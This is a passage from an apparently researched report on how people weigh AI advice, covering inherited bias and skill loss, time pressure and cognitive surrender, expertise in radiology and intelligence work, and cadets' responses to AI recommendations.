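### Inherited bias and loss of skill

People can also get worse at a task because they have stopped practising it. *Augmentation or erosion? (2026)*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of this by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish clinics. The clinics had introduced an AI that helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

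The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier examinations and in 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones. The difference was 6.0 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Because the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

An inherited bias makes people repeat the AI's particular mistakes, while a loss of skill makes them worse in general, even if the AI was accurate. The participants in the tissue experiments were worse only where the AI had been wrong or the rule gave no answer. The Polish result looks more like a loss of skill, but the detection rate would also have fallen if the doctors had begun to overlook a type of adenoma that the AI tended to miss. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the adenomas the doctors missed with those the AI missed.

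Regular practice without the AI should help an organisation's staff keep a skill, but it won't remove a bias they inherited from the AI if nobody points out their mistakes. In the third tissue experiment, people made the error just as often in the second half of their unassisted work as in the first.

Using an AI need not weaken a skill, at least for beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who used AI in their first training performed better colonoscopies later. But the study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily explain the result.

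### When an analyst could inherit a bias

None of these experiments involved intelligence analysts. Suppose an analyst uses software that marks missile launchers in satellite images, and it regularly mistakes one type of covered lorry for a launcher. She then moves to a team without the software. She would make the same mistake there only if the software's error had been consistent and she had received little feedback, and probably only if she had used the software repeatedly.

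The dots experiment provides the best evidence that consistency matters. One algorithm overestimated the share of dots moving right by about 25 points on average, while another was off by just as much but in no consistent direction. People's own estimates became more biased after working with the first algorithm, but not with the second. An analyst is therefore more likely to learn an AI's repeated mistake about one type of lorry than its unrelated false alarms. She might also make the same mistake with images too blurred for anyone to identify the vehicle, as participants did with the evenly mixed samples.

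Nobody told the medical students whether each classification was right. Analysts often lack feedback too, and may learn what was under the cover only years later, or never. An analyst would probably drop the mistake if an inspection team regularly reported back to her, but the tissue experiments did not test this, since they never compared people who got feedback with people who didn't.

Repeated use strengthened the bias within a session. In the faces experiment it grew from block to block, and in the tissue experiments people followed the wrong labels more often in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first. The experiments don't show whether months of use would strengthen it further or give an analyst time to spot the pattern. An analyst may also have years of experience with such vehicles and colleagues who would question her, whereas the participants had learned their rule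 only minutes earlier.

Her agency could spread the mistake further if it used her classifications to train the next version of the software. They would look like independent human judgements, although the old software had influenced them. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on the people whom the first one had biased, so it is unknown how far the bias would grow over several rounds. Classifications that analysts made before using the software would be safer training data.

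## How do people weigh advice when time is short?

Researchers have found that time pressure can make people rely on advice either more or less. Which effect appears seems to depend largely on whether people form their own view before they see the advice. In a crisis, an analyst may have only a minute to study a covered lorry before deciding whether to accept the software's label for it. She might lean on the software because following advice takes less effort than working out an answer, or stick with her first impression because weighing advice also takes time.

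### Advice without a deadline

Psychologists had mostly studied groups whose members decided together. In 1995, Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley studied groups in which one person, the judge, made the decision and the others could only advise. A ministry works in much the same way, since officials recommend and a minister decides. Some judges chose an answer before hearing the advice, while others heard the advice first.

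Many later judge-advisor experiments used numerical estimates, which let researchers calculate the weight on advice (how far a judge moves from her first estimate towards the adviser's). In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported that judges gave advice less weight than their own opinion, which they called egocentric discounting. They attributed it to the judge knowing the reasons for her own estimate but usually getting only a number from the adviser, which makes her own estimate seem better supported. Other explanations are that people anchor on their first estimate, or that they think their judgement is better than other people's. In their 2006 review of the field, Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal counted discounting among its most reliable findings.

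If Yaniv and Kleinberger are right, people should discount a chatbot's advice less than they discounted these advisers' advice, because a chatbot usually gives its reasons at length.

### What discounting costs

When an adviser is about as good as the judge, giving the advice less than equal weight is usually a mistake, because averaging two estimates cancels part of their errors. On the Suez Canal question from the first section, the judge's first estimate was 36 years too late and the adviser's was 39 years too early. Their average, 1867.5, is only a year and a half too early.

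Averaging helps less when both people err in the same direction. If the adviser had said 1885, which is 16 years too late, the average would have been 1895, which is 26 years too late. That error is exactly halfway between the adviser's and the judge's. So a judge who has no idea which estimate is better does at least as well, on average, by taking the midpoint as by picking one.

Suppose the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, their errors are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If the typical error of each (the standard deviation) is *s*, and the judge gives the advice a weight of *w*, the typical error of her final estimate is:

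*s* × √((1 − *w*)² + *w*²)

At a weight of 0.5, the typical error is 0.71*s*, so averaging cuts it by 29 percent. At a weight of 0.3, it is 0.76*s*, so mild discounting loses only a little of the benefit. Weights of 0 and 1 give no benefit, so a group in which some people copy the advice and the rest ignore it gains nothing, whatever its average weight.

By the same arithmetic, averaging the two estimates equally improves on the judge's own even when the adviser is less accurate, as long as the adviser's typical error is less than 1.73 times hers. This requires their errors to be largely unrelated. If an analyst and an AI both rely on the same mistaken report, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the typical error by only about 5 percent.

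### Where the time pressure falls

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one meets and adjust too little away from it. Adjusting takes effort, and people in a hurry may stop sooner. Time pressure should therefore make people rely more on an AI's advice if they see it before forming their own answer, and less if they form their own answer first.

The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is rushed. People who get only a brief look at a problem have less reason to trust their own answer and more reason to follow advice. But if they have had a good look and are rushed only after hearing the advice, they may keep their original answer.

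### When the advice comes first

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes anchoring as giving an AI's answer too much weight when combining it with other evidence. Suppose a student's record makes him three times as likely to fail a course as to pass it. An AI predicts a pass, and it is reliable enough that its prediction alone would make a pass twice as likely as a fail. Multiplying the odds gives 3 to 2 in favour of a fail. In the paper's model, an anchored person raises the AI's odds to a power greater than 1. If she squares them, they become 4 to 1. The combined odds are then 4 to 3 in favour of a pass, so she predicts a pass.

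The researchers tested whether more time weakens the anchor by having 47 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, predict whether students would pass a course. The participants first practised on 15 students and learned the right answers. They also read that the AI was 85 percent accurate, a figure that was much too high. Then they judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on screen, in four blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. Nobody could move on early, so a longer limit meant more time with each question.

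The researchers had reversed correct predictions for eight of the students, choosing cases that participants should have been able to judge for themselves. Participants rejected these wrong predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent of the time when they had 25. The trend is only just distinguishable from zero, which isn't surprising because each person saw only two such cases at each time limit.

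Extra time made much less difference for the other 28 students. The researchers' accuracy figure implies that the AI was wrong about 7 of them, yet people disagreed with only about 10 percent of its predictions at every time limit. More time seems to help people reject errors they know enough to detect, but it does little to help them reject other errors. An official given an extra hour to consider an AI's forecast on an unfamiliar subject may be just as willing to accept it.

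In a second experiment, the researchers gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. But when people also saw the AI's confidence, they were better at rejecting wrong answers that had low confidence.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared AI advice shown at the start with AI advice shown after people had given their own answer. Participants from Prolific played doctors and used a list of rules to choose a medicine for each sick alien. The best medicine for each alien earned 1 point and the second-best earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, the second-best 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, and it gave a short reason each time.

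People under time pressure had 60 seconds for each alien, shown on a timer that turned red at zero. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's then got another 20 seconds to reconsider. Everyone could overrun these limits, but a second timer showed how much of the session was left, and their job was to treat as many aliens as possible. The table gives the results for the 316 people in the second experiment, who each worked either with the timers throughout or without them.

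| Help from the AI | Seconds per alien, no timer → timer | Average score | Followed advice that wasn't the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

Time pressure clearly made people more likely to follow poor advice when they saw it before answering. When they answered for themselves first, the increase was smaller, and the researchers call it marginal. Hurried people still scored far higher with AI advice than without it, because the AI was usually right. The measure of poor advice also includes recommendations of second-best medicines, and accepting one of those to save half a minute may be sensible when other patients are waiting.

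An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant increase. Participants alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers, and they kept working quickly in the untimed shifts that followed timed ones. The untimed shifts were therefore a poor measure of how people behave when they aren't in a hurry.

### When people answer first

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had participants look at a problem, give an initial answer, see the AI's suggestion, and then give a final answer. They varied the time for the initial look and the time for the final answer separately. People with more time for the final answer were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of time for the initial look depended on the task. People tended to keep their initial answer.

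Rastogi and colleagues found the reverse, that more time made people less likely to follow the AI. Anchoring can explain both results. Rastogi's participants saw the AI's answer before committing to their own and used the extra time to move away from it, while Cao's participants used the extra time to move away from their own answers. But the tasks differed, and none of these studies varied the order of the answers and both kinds of time pressure in a single experiment.

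Less time for the first look can also push people towards the AI if it makes their own answer much worse. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people decided whether faces matched under low, medium or high time pressure, and could revise their decision after seeing the output of a facial recognition system that was right 92.3 percent of the time. They relied on the system more when they were under more pressure. That could well be the right response, since the system was so accurate and earlier studies had found that people match faces less accurately when they see them for less time. Whether hurried people also accept more of the system's mistakes is a separate question, and a more important one for a border officer.

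### Cognitive surrender

In all these experiments, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it, but officials with a chatbot open choose whether to ask. Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people that choice in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, rather than using the AI as a tool while continuing to think.

The participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Some participants could consult GPT-4o on each puzzle. Hidden instructions randomly made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one to each puzzle, with a short explanation in both cases.

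In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent right when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their own answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

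The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. The experiment also can't show how closely anyone examined an answer before accepting it, so a person who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

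These rates look very different from the discounting that Yaniv and Kleinberger found, but the situations also differed. Shaw and Nave's participants had asked for the advice and didn't have to write down their own answer first. Many had probably formed no opinion to defend.

### Thirty seconds, or a reward

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had unlimited time. In the third, 238 people earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right, while 212 got neither reward nor feedback. Everyone could use the chatbot on all puzzles but one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The chatbot figures cover only regular users, who consulted it at least twice.

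| Condition | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 30 seconds | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| No reward or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

People used the chatbot no more often with the 30-second limit (49.9 percent of puzzles) than without it (53.9 percent), perhaps because typing a question uses up some of that time. They were also no more likely to follow its wrong answers in that experiment (72.3 percent with the limit, 74.6 percent without).

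When the researchers pooled all three experiments, though, they found that time pressure increased surrender, measured by comparing how often people followed a wrong answer with how often they rejected it and found the right one. Under time pressure, successful rejections fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2 percent of the cases in which the chatbot misled its user. Failed rejections, in which people distrusted the chatbot but still got the puzzle wrong, rose by about 8 points, so the share of wrong answers that people followed rose by only about 4 points. Haste seems mainly to have made it harder for people to work out a better answer once they doubted the chatbot. Time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender relative to a successful rejection, but this estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

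People in a hurry can still have good reason to consult the chatbot. Based on the figures in the table, the chatbot would have to be right about 44 percent of the time for regular users with unlimited time to do as well as people without it. With a 30-second limit, that falls to about 35 percent, because people working alone do so much worse under the limit. These estimates are rough, since regular users chose to rely on the chatbot and may differ from other participants. But they mean that a crisis can make a system more worth consulting while making its users worse at correcting it.

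Rewards and feedback helped people tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Among those who consulted it, rejection of wrong answers rose from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. Acceptance of right answers also rose slightly, from 87.6 to 92.2 percent, so people were not just becoming more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, even when being wrong cost them money and they had just seen the chatbot fail.

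Because the same people got both rewards and feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a separate set of experiments, suggests that money has some effect by itself. When participants could earn money for correct answers, they asked an AI for advice less often and got more answers right. But having the AI available nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, and money did not bring them back to the level among people who had no AI. That could matter in a crisis, because a minister who hears that her analysts don't know may wait for better information, but she loses that warning if they give her an AI's answer instead.

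### Anxiety

A crisis also makes people anxious, perhaps more than a countdown in a puzzle does. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments on how anxiety affects the use of advice. Anxious people were more likely to seek advice and rely on it than people in a neutral mood. Other negative emotions did not have the same effect. The researchers attribute the difference to anxiety lowering people's self-confidence. Schweitzer told Knowledge at Wharton that earlier research had mostly studied anxiety as a trait of certain people, while he was interested in it as a state everyone experiences from time to time.

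Relying more on advice isn't necessarily bad. *Anxiety and Advice* (Roberto, 2012) quotes the researchers as saying that individuals discount advice "in almost every domain", so an anxious person might come closer to weighing advice and their own judgment equally, which reduces error. But anxious people also became worse at telling good advice from bad. According to *jumpy and jonesing for guidance* (Psych Your Mind, 2012), they rated advice as better in general and were less able to notice when the adviser had a conflict of interest. An anxious official would gain from a good adviser but be easier for a dishonest one to mislead.

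The study predates today's chatbots, so we can only infer that anxiety would have the same effect on advice from an AI. Another reason for caution is that Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies. The investigation concerned other papers, but this one would be safer to rely on if an independent team had repeated it with AI advice.

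### From thirty seconds to several days

None of these experiments resembles a crisis that lasts for days. Participants in the alien study took a median of under 40 minutes for the whole session, and those who predicted students' results averaged 27 minutes. They couldn't get more information, ask a colleague or postpone the decision, as governments often can. In October 1962, President Kennedy and many of his advisers first leaned towards an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but settled on a naval blockade after several days of argument.

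The experiments are closer to the individual decisions made within such days. An official may have a week to respond to an adversary but only a minute for each of the fifty recommendations that reach her in that time. Many of these will be summaries that open with a conclusion, so she will see the advice before she has thought about the question herself. Time pressure made people most likely to follow poor advice when they saw it in that order. The results from the alien study suggest that she would follow less poor advice if she first wrote down even a rough answer, which added about 14 seconds per decision in that task. She might also reject some good advice, as people do when they have little time to reconsider.

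Several days of pressure could also have effects that a short session can't reveal. Tiredness and anxiety build up, and the official may use the same AI hundreds of times. Repeated use could teach her where it goes wrong, but only if she finds out which of its answers were wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the people who got feedback learned at once whether they had been right, but an official who misjudges an adversary may not find out until the crisis is over. The effects of time pressure may also last into quieter periods. In the alien study, people who had worked against a timer kept up their pace in the next shift, when they had no timer. Practice could explain some of that speed, but if officials do the same, they may keep accepting recommendations as quickly as they did at the height of the crisis, even when they have time to check them.

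## Does expertise protect against bad AI advice?

Almost none of the participants in the experiments on haste were experts in the task. An official with twenty years in her field ought to catch more of an AI's mistakes. But if she follows wrong advice less often than a novice, that could be because she can tell which advice is wrong (discrimination) or because she rarely follows advice at all. An experiment that offers only wrong advice can't distinguish between these explanations.

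### Following less advice or better advice

Suppose an AI contradicts an official's first answer in 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The AI is right in 70 cases, and the official is right in the other 30. She follows 60 percent of the AI's right advice and 20 percent of its wrong advice. She corrects 42 of her 70 errors and keeps 24 of her 30 right answers, so she ends with 66 correct. A more cautious colleague with the same first answers follows 20 percent of the right advice and 7 percent of the wrong advice. He makes about 2 commission errors (switching from a right answer to a wrong one), compared with her 6, but he leaves 56 errors uncorrected and ends with about 42 correct.

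| | Correct if the AI is right in 70 | Correct if the AI is right in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows 60% of right advice and 20% of wrong | 66 | 74 |
| Follows 20% of right advice and 7% of wrong | 42 | 71 |
| Follows everything | 70 | 30 |
| Follows nothing | 30 | 70 |

In general, if the AI is right in a share *p* of the cases, and the person follows a share *h* of its right advice and a share *f* of its wrong advice, the share of correct final answers is:

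*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

By this formula, the official does better than her cautious colleague whenever the AI is right in more than about a quarter of their disagreements with it. She does better than someone who copies the AI only when it is right in fewer than two-thirds of them, which is why she does slightly worse than the copier in the first column.

The share *p* depends on the person as well as the AI, because it covers only the cases where they disagree. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are unrelated to those of the people using it, a novice who is right 70 percent of the time will disagree with it in 34 of 100 cases, and the AI will be right in 27 of those. An expert who is right 95 percent of the time will disagree with it in 14 cases, and the AI will be right in only 4 or 5. The expert therefore has good reason to follow the AI much less than the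 novice does. Experts who heavily discount advice are making a mistake only if they overestimate their own accuracy or underestimate the adviser's.

### National-security professionals

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran a judge-advisor experiment with 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors, and 301 people from Mechanical Turk. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph. They also gave the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. Everyone then received the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that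 it came from people.

The laypeople gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either source, less than the roughly 30 percent typical of earlier studies. They discounted people's advice too, so algorithm aversion doesn't explain much of this, and confidence in their own judgement is a more likely explanation. In another experiment in the article, 88 percent of ordinary participants preferred to stake their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another person's, but only 66 percent preferred it to their own.

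Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecast of 20 percent for an event that doesn't happen scores (0.2 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)², or 0.08. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the laypeople's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'. When it was labeled as human advice, the two groups were about equally accurate. The researchers conclude that discounting the advice made the professionals less accurate.

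That conclusion depends on only three events, and the advice was not equally good on all of them:

| Event | Probability in the advice | Happened? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla deliveries | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| Start of Brexit | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |
| Cyber sanctions | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |

Someone who could tell good advice from bad would have moved toward the advice on Tesla and held back on sanctions. The published comparison pools the three forecasts, so it can't show whether the professionals did this. Luck also matters with so few events. Tesla missed the threshold by 3,770 cars. If it had delivered 4,000 more, the same advice would have scored 1.28, and the professionals' caution might have looked wise.

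The evidence that professionals discounted the advice is stronger than the evidence that doing so made them less accurate, although expertise may not be the only reason they discounted it. The professionals were older, and 67 of the 70 were men, compared with about half of the laypeople. They were also not all seasoned forecasters. On a scale of how often they made forecasts at work, from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), they averaged 3.7. But Logg and colleagues cite a similar finding that attorneys gave less weight than law students to advice about likely verdicts.

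### Intelligence staff and explainable AI

The professionals in that experiment received only a number. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, tested whether intelligence staff work better with explainable AI, which shows how it reached its output. Hood recruited 75 imagery analysts, of whom 47 finished. They averaged about eight years of experience.

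The analysts counted four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images, with the help of a count that supposedly came from an AI. One group saw only the count, while the other saw a table of statistics for six models and had to work out which fitted best. Hood had actually drawn the counts at random from a range centred on the right answer, so they were right on average, but the count any one analyst saw could be far off.

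Analysts with the fuller format miscounted by 3.9 on average, compared with 6.1 for those who saw only a number. The group with only a number reported relying more on the AI, though that difference was borderline and their answers were no closer to the AI's. Hood repeated the experiment with 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who counted mistakes in written documents. People with the short format again reported more reliance, but their answers did not reflect it. Because the fuller format improved accuracy without increasing reliance, Hood suggests that people with it worked harder on the task.

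The monograph's summary of key findings reverses what participants reported, stating that they relied more on the more explainable advice. For the second experiment, it gives the same pair of averages for errors as for reported reliance, so at least one pair is probably a misprint. Despite these problems, the main lesson is that what professionals say about their reliance on an AI may be a poor guide to what they do. The experiments included no laypeople and did not compare right advice with wrong, so they don't show whether expertise protected the professionals.

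Hood's other experiments did compare "experts" with "nonexperts", but the experts were Mechanical Turk workers who had taken a rigged test that made them feel knowledgeable about film production. The nonexperts accepted more of an AI's recommendations when the format of the recommendations changed between practice and the real task (from words to percentages, for example), but the supposed experts did not. Apparently, feeling like an expert was enough to change how people responded to advice, even without actual knowledge.

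### Radiologists at three levels of experience

Medicine offers better evidence, because researchers know the correct diagnosis, can decide when the advice is wrong, and can compare beginners with veterans of the same profession. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

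| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI did influence the very experienced radiologists, whose accuracy was 37 points lower when its suggestions were wrong. They did far better than beginners when the AI was wrong and no worse when it was right, as one would expect if they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. But the same pattern could also come from being better at reading mammograms. BI-RADS has more than two categories, so a radiologist who rejects a wrong suggestion still has to find the right category, and no readings were done without the AI to show how well each group did alone.

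The system made 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Given the rates in the table, the very experienced radiologists were correct about 71 percent of the time overall and the inexperienced about 62 percent. On this test, the very experienced radiologists therefore did about as well as if they had copied every suggestion, which would have scored 70 percent. A product that was wrong 30 percent of the time would probably not stay in use for long, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the experiment measured responses to a simulated system rather than a deployed one.

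A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans, with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 falsely marked cases as unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 when they saw the AI's marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. Since the very experienced readers did no better than the inexperienced ones on these cases when working alone, their resistance to the AI's errors doesn't seem to come only from a better first reading. However, the three groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

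Protection against bad AI advice may not take decades to acquire. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiologists in training before and after a rotation in breast imaging. Misleading estimates from a language model nearly halved the early-stage group's diagnostic accuracy on cancerous cases. The advanced group did about as well whether the estimates were right or wrong, but they may simply have ignored the model. Ignoring it would have done them little harm, because they chose the right next step for 88 percent of cancerous cases when the model was right and 96 percent when it was wrong (a difference that could easily be chance).

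### Physicians with a chatbot

A chatbot gives a diagnosis with reasons, while the AI tools radiologists use usually give a mark or a category. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of how physicians deal with a chatbot's errors, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

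Physicians who received only error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases. For those who received some flawed recommendations, the figures were 73.3 and 76.1 percent. These averages understate the effect of the flawed advice, because the second group also received three sound recommendations. If they did as well as the first group on those three cases, they got the diagnosis right in only about 62 percent of the flawed ones. The trial had no group without the chatbot, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It does show that a medical degree and training in AI were not enough to stop physicians from following wrong advice they were free to ignore.

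*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that compared accuracy with and without AI support. Correct support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while incorrect support made accuracy worse than it was without AI.

Physicians can also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and left others with conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 participants scored 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some of that gap may reflect how the physicians questioned the model rather than a decision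 to reject its answers. But if most of them had adopted GPT-4's answers, the two groups' scores would very likely have been further apart.

Specialists seem to gain less from good AI advice than generalists do. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models diagnosed rare blood diseases about as accurately as physicians. Their suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. If an organisation gives everyone the same AI, its less-experienced staff will therefore probably account for most of the benefit from good advice and most of the harm from bad advice.

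### What the expert needs to know

Comparing these studies suggests that expertise helps most when the expert can check the advice against independent evidence, though none of them was designed to test when it helps. For example, a radiologist who doubts an aneurysm the AI has marked can look at the vessel again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

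Feedback probably matters too, because experts learn from it which of their judgements to trust. A radiologist may learn from a biopsy within weeks whether a suspicious shadow was cancer. Logg and colleagues point out that it may take years or decades to learn whether some forecasts, such as those about conflicts between nations, were accurate. An analyst can therefore spend a career on a country and become very confident without becoming much better at predicting what it will do. Her experience would then lead her to discount advice without helping her tell good advice from bad.

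Experts may also be more likely to have an answer before the advice arrives. Hood cites research in which chess grandmasters and other experts recognised familiar patterns, while novices had to reason through the problem. In the study of alien patients, people under time pressure followed poor advice less often if they gave their own answer first. An expert who recognises a case immediately may get some of that benefit without having to write an answer down. Recognition helps less with unfamiliar cases, and it could mislead an expert if a new case only resembles an old one.

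The limits of an official's knowledge are harder to see than a radiologist's, because a single policy question usually crosses several fields. Suppose an arms-control expert asks a chatbot whether a rival's new factory breaks a treaty. She knows the treaty well and would notice a misquoted clause. But the answer also depends on whether the factory's furnaces could make parts for missile engines, which she knows no more about than any other educated person. If the chatbot gets the treaty right and the furnaces wrong, she can't catch the error from her own knowledge. She may even be more inclined to believe it, as people were when an assistant had already helped them with questions they could answer themselves.

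## How do soldiers and cadets respond to AI recommendations?

Most experiments find that soldiers and cadets follow AI advice less readily than critics of military AI fear, but press reports from Gaza describe officers who approved targets within seconds. AI advice is much easier to check in some military decisions than in others. A soldier who doubts that an aircraft is hostile may be able to look at its wings again, while an officer approving a strike may know little about the target beyond what is on the screen. Researchers have run experiments on both kinds of decision.

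### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Sweden. In Russia and China, they sampled only city dwellers. Participants did the aircraft task described in the first section. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify an aircraft that had some of its features hidden.

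The software randomly chose whether the recommendation they then saw came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. One of the nine conditions had no recommendation.

To study how a person's background in AI affects their reliance on it, the researchers combined familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience of using it into an index from 0 to 1. They then used a statistical model to estimate the chance that a person would change an answer after AI advice. The chance was 20 percent for people with the lowest score, rose to 25 percent as scores increased, then fell to 16 percent for people with the highest score. The researchers take this as support for their theory that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much.

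The right-hand end of that curve is less certain than it looks, because the 16 percent seems to describe a perfect score of 1, and the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. The model's published coefficients imply about 19 percent at that score, so the best-informed people in the sample changed their answers about as often as the least informed.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake either, because about half the recommendations were right. Better evidence comes from the people who had done badly during practice. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the changes made on an AI's advice were corrections, and the rest were new errors. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent were corrections. The people with the most background were therefore better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, not just less likely to follow them.

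Many participants could hardly tell the aircraft apart. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can't do the task lose nothing by deferring to an adviser, so the study is better evidence of how untrained people treat AI than of how a competent operator would.

### Cadets and people their age

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to West Point cadets, who were better at it. In May 2025, they emailed 529 cadets in an introductory international relations course that all cadets must take. The 236 who completed the survey received a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

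| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference is much too large to be chance. The bottom row shows this result as a share of the rounds with wrong advice, not of all counted rounds, using a statistical model of 870 such rounds that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. If half of the recommendations were wrong, the unadjusted shares are 7.8 percent for the cadets (20 of about 258 rounds) and 18 percent for the public (143 of about 796), so the adjustment makes little difference.

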